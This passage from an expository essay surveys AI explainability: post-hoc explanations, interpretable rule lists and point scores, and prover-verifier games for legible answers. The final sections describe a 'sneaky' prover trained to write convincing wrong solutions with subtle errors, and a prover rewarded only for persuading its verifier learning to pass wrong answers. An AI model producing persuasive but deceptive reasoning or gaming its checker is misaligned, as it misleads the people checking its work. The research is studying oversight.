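Still, people can invent a simple model that is merely false, so simplicity is weak evidence of a good idealization. It is also unclear how anyone could tell a good explanation from a just-so story if nobody understands the original network. Fleisher replies that scientists also know bats and the climate only through models, and that they judge those models by how well they predict. Explanations of AI may even be easier to test, because a developer can paste snow behind a husky and check whether the network's output changes, while nobody can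 rerun the evolution of bats.

Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which feature mattered most for the same decision, and that some methods fail when someone deliberately tries to fool them. He takes no position on whether successful uses are rare at the moment. His argument refutes the claim that an inexact account can never give understanding, but it leaves open whether any particular account does.

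### Telling a good idealization from a bad one

In 2021 RIVM, a Dutch health institute, built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The institute later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the model with the gas law. Both contain deliberate falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's falsehood affected the answer to the question people were asking.

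Sullivan suggests ways to test which kind of distortion an explanation contains. One is to check whether the simple model gives the same output as the original for every input. Current methods fail this test. In one comparison she cites, the best agreed with the original only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Passing wouldn't be enough anyway, since the formula 40A + 30B matches all the lender's decisions but doesn't show the interaction.

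A second test is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. Dana's explanation gives no weight to the fact that she applied online, and the lender would still reject her without it, so the explanation passes. The one-feature version of LIME, which mentions only her late payment, fails because it treats her debt as irrelevant, yet the lender would approve her without the debt. Sullivan knew of no experiment that measures how often the usual methods pass this test. She suspects they don't pass it reliably, since researchers have made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most.

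LIME's two-feature formula for Dana passes both tests, and it is enough if she only wants to know which of her problems counted. But she couldn't use it to work out how far her score would fall if she cleared her debt.

The gas law and explanations of AI decisions also have very different audiences. Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. A physicist working with a highly compressed gas will switch to another equation. Many people who receive an explanation of an AI system's decision know nothing about how such systems work, so they can't tell when to stop relying on the explanation.

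Páez likewise requires the people who build approximations to make them as faithful as possible and to be completely open about their limitations. He also admits that approximations "can provide false assurances of comprehensibility".

So the comparison with science works best for developers, who can rerun LIME with different settings, measure how well its formula fits, and try it on cases where they expect it to fail. Dana only gets a letter, and it would help if that letter said where the formula is accurate, for example "this formula is accurate to within 7.5 points for applicants with at least one of your two problems, and is off by more than 20 points for applicants with neither". But she would need to know how to use that information, and lenders would have to be willing to print it.

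Páez is less enthusiastic than Fleisher about methods like LIME. He thinks that changing inputs and watching the outputs supports only weak generalizations, and that people need some grasp of the whole model before they can say what it would do in a new situation. Otherwise, he says, they are trusting it as they would an oracle. He prefers approximating the whole model, for example with a decision tree.

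### Approximations with stated limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of after-the-fact explanations in scientific research. Oh argues that they should meet a standard called *bounded factivity*, which means being true within limits that the researchers state openly. Researchers use an explanation to find a pattern in the model's behavior, then interpret the pattern using what they know about the subject and test it against new measurements. Oh accepts that general-purpose methods can be unreliable, some provably so, and recommends methods designed for the task.

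Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations because they only approximate the model. Oh answers that an interpretable model also only approximates the world, and people accept it anyway. That is true, but the two cases aren't quite parallel. Any model can misrepresent the world, and an after-the-fact explanation adds a second source of error because it can also misrepresent the model.

Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognize the disease in stained sections of human pancreas, then used several explanation methods to see which parts of the tissue the networks relied on. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on nerve tissue and on alpha and delta cells, which make other hormones. The explanations also identified fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing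 cells, as important.

Klein and colleagues then measured the distances directly, in micrometres, and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. This finding doesn't depend on whether the explanation was faithful, because anyone can check the distances without the network. But it is an association, so the fat cells might damage the islets, or they might accumulate as a result of the disease. Oh acknowledges relying mainly on this one study and not having worked out how to measure whether an explanation's limits are tight enough.

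### What an opaque model can show about the world

The diabetes researchers used the network only as a means of understanding the disease. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is usually *link uncertainty* rather than the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

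She starts with a model that is hardly opaque. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbors were of its own kind. This is a *how-possibly* explanation because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. A *how-actually* explanation would show that they did, which studying the checkerboard can't establish. Years later, surveys of real people provided limited evidence that they did.

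Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need a biopsy, and why. The other was given dating-site photographs of a gay person and a straight person and picked out which was which. With five pictures of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features it used, such as grooming and pose, have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Although the network was accurate, we learned very little from it about the origins of sexual orientation.

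Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan still credits these models with explaining too much. In her view, a network detects that some things carry information about others, but scientists still lack the causal mechanism that connects them, which she calls *mechanism uncertainty*. The disagreement is partly about where the problem lies, since on either view scientists have to look outside the network to solve it. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that a model needs more outside validation and more transparency when mistakes would have more serious consequences.

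### Two sound links that don't make a chain

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better methods might not close the gap. Even if a model predicted a disease perfectly, and an explanation described the model perfectly, the explanation might not describe the disease. Oh, who defended after-the-fact explanation in 2024, wrote this paper with the computer scientist Helen Jin.

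They describe the situation as a chain:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Here f is the phenomenon, h\* is a model that approximates it, and g\* is an explanation that approximates the model. Scientists measure the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so the explanation can be wrong about that even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation is perfectly faithful to it.

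Oh and Jin work up to this through three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks did well on images they had not seen. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The maps were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different places, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. But the maps highlighted markers and cloudy lungs in exactly the same way, so it took someone who knew about X-rays to see that only the cloudiness was a sign of disease.

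New hospitals exposed that mistake, but they won't expose every mistake. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones everywhere that researchers can test. A model that responds to posture and a model that responds to disease will then make identical predictions for every available patient, so more testing of the same kind can't separate them. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would settle the matter. To find or create one, though, researchers have to suspect posture already and know how to vary it separately from the disease. (A faithful explanation would at least tell them that the model uses posture. A doctor would recognize this as a problem at once, but a scientist working on something less familiar might take it for a discovery.)

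In the last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses nothing spurious. Two programs that Sullivan describes for another purpose illustrate this. Both calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One keeps a running product, and the other writes out the whole chain of multiplications before doing any of them, but they always give the same answer. If a natural process works like the first program and a scientist trains a model that happens to work like the second, her model is perfectly reliable, but a perfectly faithful explanation of it describes a process that doesn't occur in nature. Another scientist, whose model happens to work like the first program, would have a true explanation and exactly the same evidence as the first scientist. Oh and Jin conclude that this second scientist would be right by luck and so wouldn't have knowledge.

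One response is to build known causes into the model, so that it can only work the way nature does. Oh and Jin agree that this can help. A model that has to go through the right steps can't substitute posture for disease. But then the scientists have supplied the structure themselves and haven't learned it from the explanation. The model can also still carry out each step in its own way, so the same problem comes back at a finer level of detail.

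The argument's only assumption is that different processes can produce identical results. It applies only to people who want to learn how something like diabetes or an infection works. Oh and Jin accept that people can rely on a good model's predictions and can learn about the model from a faithful explanation. Dana asked about the lender's model, so the argument doesn't count against giving her an explanation.

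### Hypotheses that scientists can test

According to Oh and Jin, an explanation can give those people a candidate hypothesis. Even for that, the explanation has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or suggest something they can test; otherwise it only describes an instrument.

A search for new antibiotics shows how explaining a model after the fact can work well. Felix Wong and his colleagues measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells, and trained neural networks on the results. As *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* reports, they then used the networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds. A list of promising compounds doesn't show what they have in common, so the team used a search algorithm to find the parts of each molecule that accounted for a high score.

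The team hypothesized that compounds sharing such a part would kill bacteria. This led them to a new structural class of antibiotics that works against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that it was effective in infected mice. The mouse results are much better evidence that the compounds work than the explanation was, because whether they work doesn't depend on how accurately the algorithm described the networks.

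A drug search can succeed without this kind of explanation, since an earlier network had found another antibiotic, halicin, without one. The explanation added a pattern that chemists could look for in other molecules. It did not show how the compounds kill bacteria, which has to be learned from experiments on the bacteria.

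## The case for a simpler reasoning process: models that are their own explanation

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She has in mind decisions like bail, where a judge who reads a misleading explanation of a defendant's risk score can't test the score before deciding. A misleading explanation does little harm in drug chemistry, because experiments will show whether a compound works before any patient takes it.

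### Rudin's argument

Rudin starts by arguing, and Fleisher accepts, that an explanation that always matched the opaque model would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation worth adding is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and readers usually can't tell which. So they don't know whether to trust the explanation, or the model if the explanation was their reason for trusting it.

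Rudin adds that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture the network used but not what it did with that part, so they explain the wrong label and the right one equally well.

Her other complaints are about problems with complicated models that no explanation would fix. COMPAS, the proprietary score that American courts use, needs more than 130 inputs by her count. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file, compared with 5% for a model that needs five inputs. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it's left out, which they would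 see if they could read the model.

Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. But in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say that opaque models are probably fine for advertising, and for tasks where a person can check and correct the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan.

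Their general recipe for an interpretable model is

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f)$$

Here f is a candidate model and the $z_i$ are n past cases. The loss measures how badly f predicts them, the penalty measures how hard f is to read, and C sets how much accuracy the builders would give up for readability. The builders can also impose strict limits, such as a maximum number of inputs. What counts as readable depends on the subject. A short list of inputs helps a loan officer understand a model, but limiting a photograph classifier to five pixels would not make it easier to understand.

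### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built one from ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
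2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. In their tests, rule lists built this way were right about 66.5% of the time, compared with about 66.0% for COMPAS.

The list looks like something a probation officer might have scribbled down, but an algorithm called CORELS chose it from an enormous number of alternatives. With 100 possible conditions there are already more than nine billion lists of five rules. CORELS looks for the list d that minimizes

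$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong and K is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least 1% of the cases.

CORELS avoids checking every list by ruling out whole families of them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of the cases wrong, so its R is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The program then considers a pair of opening rules that together misclassify 35% of all the cases. Later rules can't correct those errors, because only the first rule that fits a person counts. Every list that opens this way therefore has an R of at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, and the program can discard them all. When no family is left to check, the best list found provably has the lowest R of any such list on the training data. If it still predicts badly, its builders know that the search didn't miss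 a better list for that data.

Older tree-building algorithms come with no such assurance, because they choose one question at a time and never go back to fix a bad choice. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees on a standard test problem. An algorithm from 1984 produced a tree with 16 endpoints that correctly classified about 69% of new cases. A newer algorithm, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, produced a tree with nine endpoints that correctly classified about 73%. This search takes more computation. In 2021 the best methods of this kind could handle thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the number of features.

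Anyone who reads the Florida list can find things to object to. It predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with a clean record, but not for a man of 21 or a woman of 20 with the same record. A defense lawyer could raise both points in court without hiring an expert.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complicated models than it first appears, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The rule list is therefore a good reason for courts not to pay for a secret score, but it doesn't show that a few lines could replace something like the heart network. The rule list is also easy to read but not very good, since it is wrong about a third of defendants.

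### Point scores

Doctors often use scores that they can add up at the bedside. Usually a panel of experts picks the points, or a statistician fits a regression and rounds off the weights. Rounding can make a score useless. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) rounded the weights of a model that predicted which bank customers would open an account after a marketing call. Every weight became zero, so every customer got the same score.

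Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole-number points from the start. In the form that Rudin gives, it solves

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10, \ldots, 10\}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0]$$

where $b_j$ is the number of points for feature j, $x_{ij}$ is that feature's value for person i, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened to that person and −1 if it didn't. The first term penalizes predicted probabilities that are far from what happened. The second adds a fixed charge for every feature the score uses.

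Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a score for intensive care patients whose brain activity they were monitoring with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The data covered 5,427 recordings with 87 variables each. The score could use at most six of them, and its points had to agree with medical knowledge, so that a history of seizures, for instance, could never lower the risk. RiskSLIM produced this:

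| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta or bilateral periodic discharges | 1 |
| Patterns with superimposed fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Prior seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with s points has a probability of $1/(1+e^{3-s})$ of having a seizure in the next 24 hours. That is about 5% for zero points, 27% for two, 50% for three and 73% for four.

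A patient with prior seizures, epileptiform discharges and brief rhythmic discharges has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, so her risk is 73%. If her doctor doubts that the brief rhythmic discharges are real, he can leave them out and see at once that the risk falls to 27%. He can work out any counterfactual himself, so he doesn't need a counterfactual explanation. On recordings that RiskSLIM had not used, the score ranked a patient who went on to have a seizure above one who didn't about 82% of the time.

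### Additive models and the asthma mistake

Points are clumsy for quantities such as age or temperature, where the risk may stay flat for a while and then rise sharply. An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The constant $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_j$ is a curve that anyone can plot, and each optional $f_{jk}$ shows how two features act together. Dana's lender already has a model of this kind, with one term for the late payment, one for the debt and one for the two together.

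The curves can be as flexible as their builders like. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, use a small neural network to draw each one. An actuary can plot what each network does to the price, so nobody has to understand its weights. Penalties during training remove features that barely matter, keep the curves smooth and make them only rise or only fall where insurers require it. Laub and colleagues report that the model beat most of its rivals, including opaque ones, on both simulated and real insurance data.

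The best-known argument for additive models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

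The rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying was true of the records, but doctors knew it was dangerously wrong as a guide to treatment. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so good that these patients died less often than the others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They decided not to use the network on patients, partly because it might contain similar mistakes that no readable rule had revealed.

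Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and fitted an additive model with terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models, and it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the mistake was visible in the asthma term, which an expert could correct by hand. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not have worked, because a model can learn the same pattern from other features that tend to accompany asthma.

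An explanation added to the neural network might also have revealed the problem, just as LIME revealed that a classifier was relying on the snow behind the huskies. But someone would have had to request explanations for the right patients, and then find a way to repair a network in which asthma has no term of its own. Both methods need a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous. Doctors can inspect every curve in an additive model, but a curve that is wrong in a way nobody expects will still look like a real finding.

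### Readable parts in larger systems

Rule lists and point scores need inputs that are informative on their own, such as age. Individual pixels and words depend too much on context, so for images and text, researchers have tried to make part of a large network readable instead.

For images, Rudin's group adds a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from training. One network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of particular sparrows it was trained on. Those comparisons determine the answer, so they show how the network reached it, unlike an explanation produced afterward. But the network also learned its own standard of resemblance, and the comparisons don't explain that standard.

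Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's case but argues that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes letting the language model read and write while a Bayesian network does the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on the others. For a benefit application, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency, and the Bayesian network would work out whether the applicant is eligible. The applicant could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli acknowledges that turning ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If an applicant writes that she is "between jobs, but helping my brother", the language model has to decide whether she is employed, and that step is as opaque as before.

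The most ambitious attempt changes the language model itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score. In Steerling that score has to be a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for the word y, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of a concept c that people can recognize, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the score that the concepts don't account for. Suppose the word "goal" scores 4, of which "sports" contributes 2.5, "business planning" contributes 1 and the remainder is 0.5. Switching off "sports" lowers the score to exactly 1.5. People can use the same switch to steer what the model writes.

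The model needed examples of the concepts, so Guide Labs built a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. During training, the company also hid random words and had the model fill them in, so it has practice with missing words. Methods like LIME delete words from the input of models that may never have been trained on text with gaps, so the change in output may come partly from the unfamiliar gap.

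Madsen and colleagues require more of an explanation than a correct sum. The concepts must help produce the output, and their contributions must predict the effect of changing them, considering only changes that occurred in the model's training. Each concept's label must also describe it accurately. Finally, the concepts together must account for enough of the score, because a model could otherwise satisfy the equation while putting almost everything into the remainder.

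To measure how the concept layer affects training, they trained matched models with and without it, using amounts of computation that ranged over a factor of about a thousand. The layer made training slightly less efficient, but this loss didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and less of the score came from the remainder. The layer takes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because those models also had more training, this comparison can't isolate the effect of making a model interpretable, and the matched models are better evidence.

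Steerling is only partly its own explanation. The concept layer sits at the end of an otherwise ordinary network, and the sum doesn't show how that network computed that "sports" was relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

### Readable rules that are still hard to understand

A decision tree with 5,000 branches is too big for a person to take in, so builders limit the size. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) allow at most eight terms, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many things people can keep in mind at once. A rule list also gets harder to use as it grows, because the fortieth rule applies only to people who didn't match any of the first 39.

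Rudin answers that the reasons for a long model's decisions can still be short if its rules don't depend on their order. A lender might have hundreds of rules, such as refusing anyone with at least four bad past trades, or anyone with both a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent trades. Each rule is enough for a refusal, so a rejected applicant needs to see only one. That rule is like an anchor that is guaranteed to hold. But an applicant who fixes that problem may be refused under another rule, and an official checking the lender for discrimination still has to read all of them.

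The inputs can be obscure even when the arithmetic is easy. Neurologists train extensively to recognize the patterns in the seizure score, but the patient's family could add up the points without knowing what any of them meant. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013) gives an even simpler score for breast tumors. The score is the sum of the grades for clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and bare nuclei, minus 10, and a tumor is classified as malignant if the result is positive. A specialist assigns the grades by looking at cells, and may be no better at explaining a grade than the radiologist was at explaining her hunch. Still, two doctors who disagree about the tumor can find out which grade they disagree about and look at the cells again.

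It can be harder to tell what an input means with machines. Madsen and colleagues warn of *concept leakage*, where, for example, a concept labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The sum would still be exact, and switching the concept off would have the predicted effect, but people reading the label would misunderstand what the model was using.

Many short models may also be equally accurate but disagree about a particular person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this with 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia. They built scores with whole-number points and required that progress in rehabilitation, such as more education, could never raise a prisoner's risk. The equally accurate scores agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case, but not always. A prisoner who got a bad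 result could reasonably ask why the prison used this score and not another, which the points alone don't explain. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these scores assigns. The problem may be smaller with more data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that RiskSLIM, run on five overlapping portions of a large Kentucky data set, often produced the same score all five times.

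The objection that goes deepest is that people can follow a rule perfectly without knowing why it works. Angelino and colleagues say that their rule lists only predict and can't guide policy, because they don't describe causes. The paper with the tumor score has a striking example, a score for whether a young person who grew up in out-of-home care will commit a violent crime:

$$\text{score} = 9 \times \text{weapon use} - 10 \times \text{petty theft} - 9 \times \text{employment} - 1$$

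Each item is 1 if it has ever applied to the person and 0 otherwise, and a positive score predicts violence. Someone who has used a weapon, has never had a job and has never committed petty theft scores 8. If the same person had also committed petty theft, the score would be −2, and the model would predict no violence. A social worker can see from the formula that petty theft lowers the score and that this needs explaining, but she would have to look outside the model for the explanation. The effect might reflect how the authorities treated young thieves, as the asthma rule reflected intensive care, or it might be an accident of the data.

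## The case for answers that can be checked, however they were reached

The social worker could follow every step of the violence score and still not know whether its result was right. Conversely, suppose a woman who is quick with numbers tells us that 8,051 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97. We may not know how she found those factors, and she may not know either, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that she is right.

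Some researchers want AI systems to support their answers in the same way. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call an answer *legible* if it comes with reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They distinguish a legible answer, which lets a reader check whether it is correct, from an explanation of how the model reasoned, even if it reasoned badly. They compare a legible answer to a judge's written opinion, whose argument an appeals court can check even if the judge decided on instinct.

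The rationalization objection has much less force against answers like these. If the account is a valid proof, the answer is right whether or not the model reasoned that way. (Whether the steps a language model writes down match its behavior is a separate question.)

### Christiano's question

In *Human arguments and AI control*, an early Arbital essay on getting AI systems to do what people want, the researcher Paul Christiano considers defining a good action as one that a person would judge to be good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The definition is practical, because developers could train AI systems to produce such explanations. But the training would favor whichever explanation was most convincing, honest or not. The approach would therefore work only if people could tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that a system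 had chosen for their persuasiveness.

Christiano doesn't know whether this is possible even in principle. There may be "an inherent gap" between the conclusions a system can reach and the ones it can convincingly justify to someone else. If there is, people who insist on checkable answers will have to give up some correct ones.

AI systems at the time explained themselves too poorly to test this, so Christiano proposed testing it on people. In his example, an undergraduate has to predict the result of a new experiment by consulting a few physicists who don't care about the student or the truth. The student has little time and controls only what the physicists are rewarded for. He might ask one physicist for a prediction, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. The organizers would then compare the student's answers with the ones the physicists would have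 given if they had wanted to help. Christiano suggested trying this for two to eight hours at a time, with various subjects and rules.

A good result with human experts would still leave doubts about AI. An AI system's way of thinking may be much stranger to the undergraduate than a physicist's, and Christiano worried more about this than about the difference in ability. Human experts may also argue fairly out of habit or be bad at lying, so a set of rules could look safe only because nobody had seriously tried to abuse it.

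### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have a precise way of saying what makes an answer checkable. A *prover* makes a claim and offers support for it, and a *verifier* accepts or rejects it. If the claim is that a number isn't prime, the prover can offer two whole numbers larger than 1, and the verifier can multiply them. This arrangement has two valuable properties:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can always get a true claim accepted. Every number above 1 that isn't prime has two such factors to show.
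- *Soundness*: no prover, however cunning, can get a false claim accepted. No two such numbers multiply to a prime.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A verifier who accepts everything is complete, and one who rejects everything is sound.

Soundness is also easy to lose without noticing. Suppose a lazy verifier checks only the last digit of the product. A cheat could tell him that 8,053, which is prime, equals 89 × 97, and he would accept because 9 × 7 ends in 3. He would discover this weakness only if somebody tried to fool him, because honest people's factors always pass his test.

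Kirchner and colleagues adapt both conditions to a model that solves problems. Let h be the prover whose answers people will use, and let v be 1 if the verifier accepts a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Then for every problem x, and for every prover s of the same kind as h,

$$\text{correct}(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{correct}(x, s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, s(x)) = 0$$

The first line is completeness. It's stricter than in the example because it also requires h to get every problem right. The second line is soundness. "Correct" here refers only to the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a bad step still counts as correct. Real language models can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that holds up against a limited set of attacks.

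### The prover-verifier game

The OpenAI researchers tested this on grade-school math problems with known answers. The prover and verifier were both language models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers hoped that if such a weak model could check a solution, a person in a hurry could too.

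A single prover played two roles. In the *helpful* role its job was to write a convincing correct solution, and in the *sneaky* role its job was to write a convincing wrong one. Each round of training had two phases:

1. Train the verifier. It gets correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round these come from the original prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, including sneaky ones that fooled earlier verifiers.
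2. Train the prover. It writes a batch of solutions in one of its roles, the verifier scores them, and the prover gets a reward for each.

Both models start again from their original state every round, so only the verifier's training examples change.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. Any solution that scores no better than average gets −1. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its answer suits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1:

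| Final answer | Score | Compared with average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gains nothing from a correct solution unless the verifier finds it convincing, so the third solution does no better than the fourth, even though the third has the right answer. This requirement pushes the prover toward solutions that a weaker model can follow.

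Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any helpful solution that was wrong or any sneaky solution that was right. This worked worse, and they suspect the reason is that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize sneaky solutions without learning to check the math. In another version they dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round the prover eventually found ways to score well with wrong answers, and they stopped when fewer than a fifth of its answers were right.

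The verifier also has to be the right size. With a verifier a tenth as large as the one in the main experiment, training was unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. With one as large as the prover, the verifier didn't get harder to fool from round to round, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. (The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.)

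With the main reward and a verifier of a suitable size, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that passed, and its mistakes became harder to spot. In an early round, one of its solutions included the errors 45 + 90 = 110, three hours = 150 minutes, and 150 − 110 = 33. In a later round, it had to calculate the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four gallons of paint instead of three. The rest of the calculation followed correctly from that.

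### The effect on human checkers, and the cost

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They collected nearly 16,000 judgments, balanced between right and wrong solutions.

For comparison, they also trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's. In the game with a verifier, contractors got faster and more accurate from one round to the next. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were right. The contractors had no part in the training, so something the prover learned from a small language model carried over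 to people.

But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It looks like the gap Christiano asked about, since the model could solve many problems only when it didn't also have to satisfy the verifier.

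In a pilot study, however, ten contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds than in earlier ones. Training had made the verifier harder to fool, but the contractors hadn't had that training, and the prover's mistakes had become more convincing. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the figures.

The method needs problems whose answers are known, at least during training, and the researchers tried it on only one fairly easy set. It also needs reasons that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which is easy to do but very hard to justify to someone else. The radiologist's hunch about a mammogram is similar. There may be no short argument for the heart network's conclusions either, but an ultrasound can still check them.

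### A separate translator

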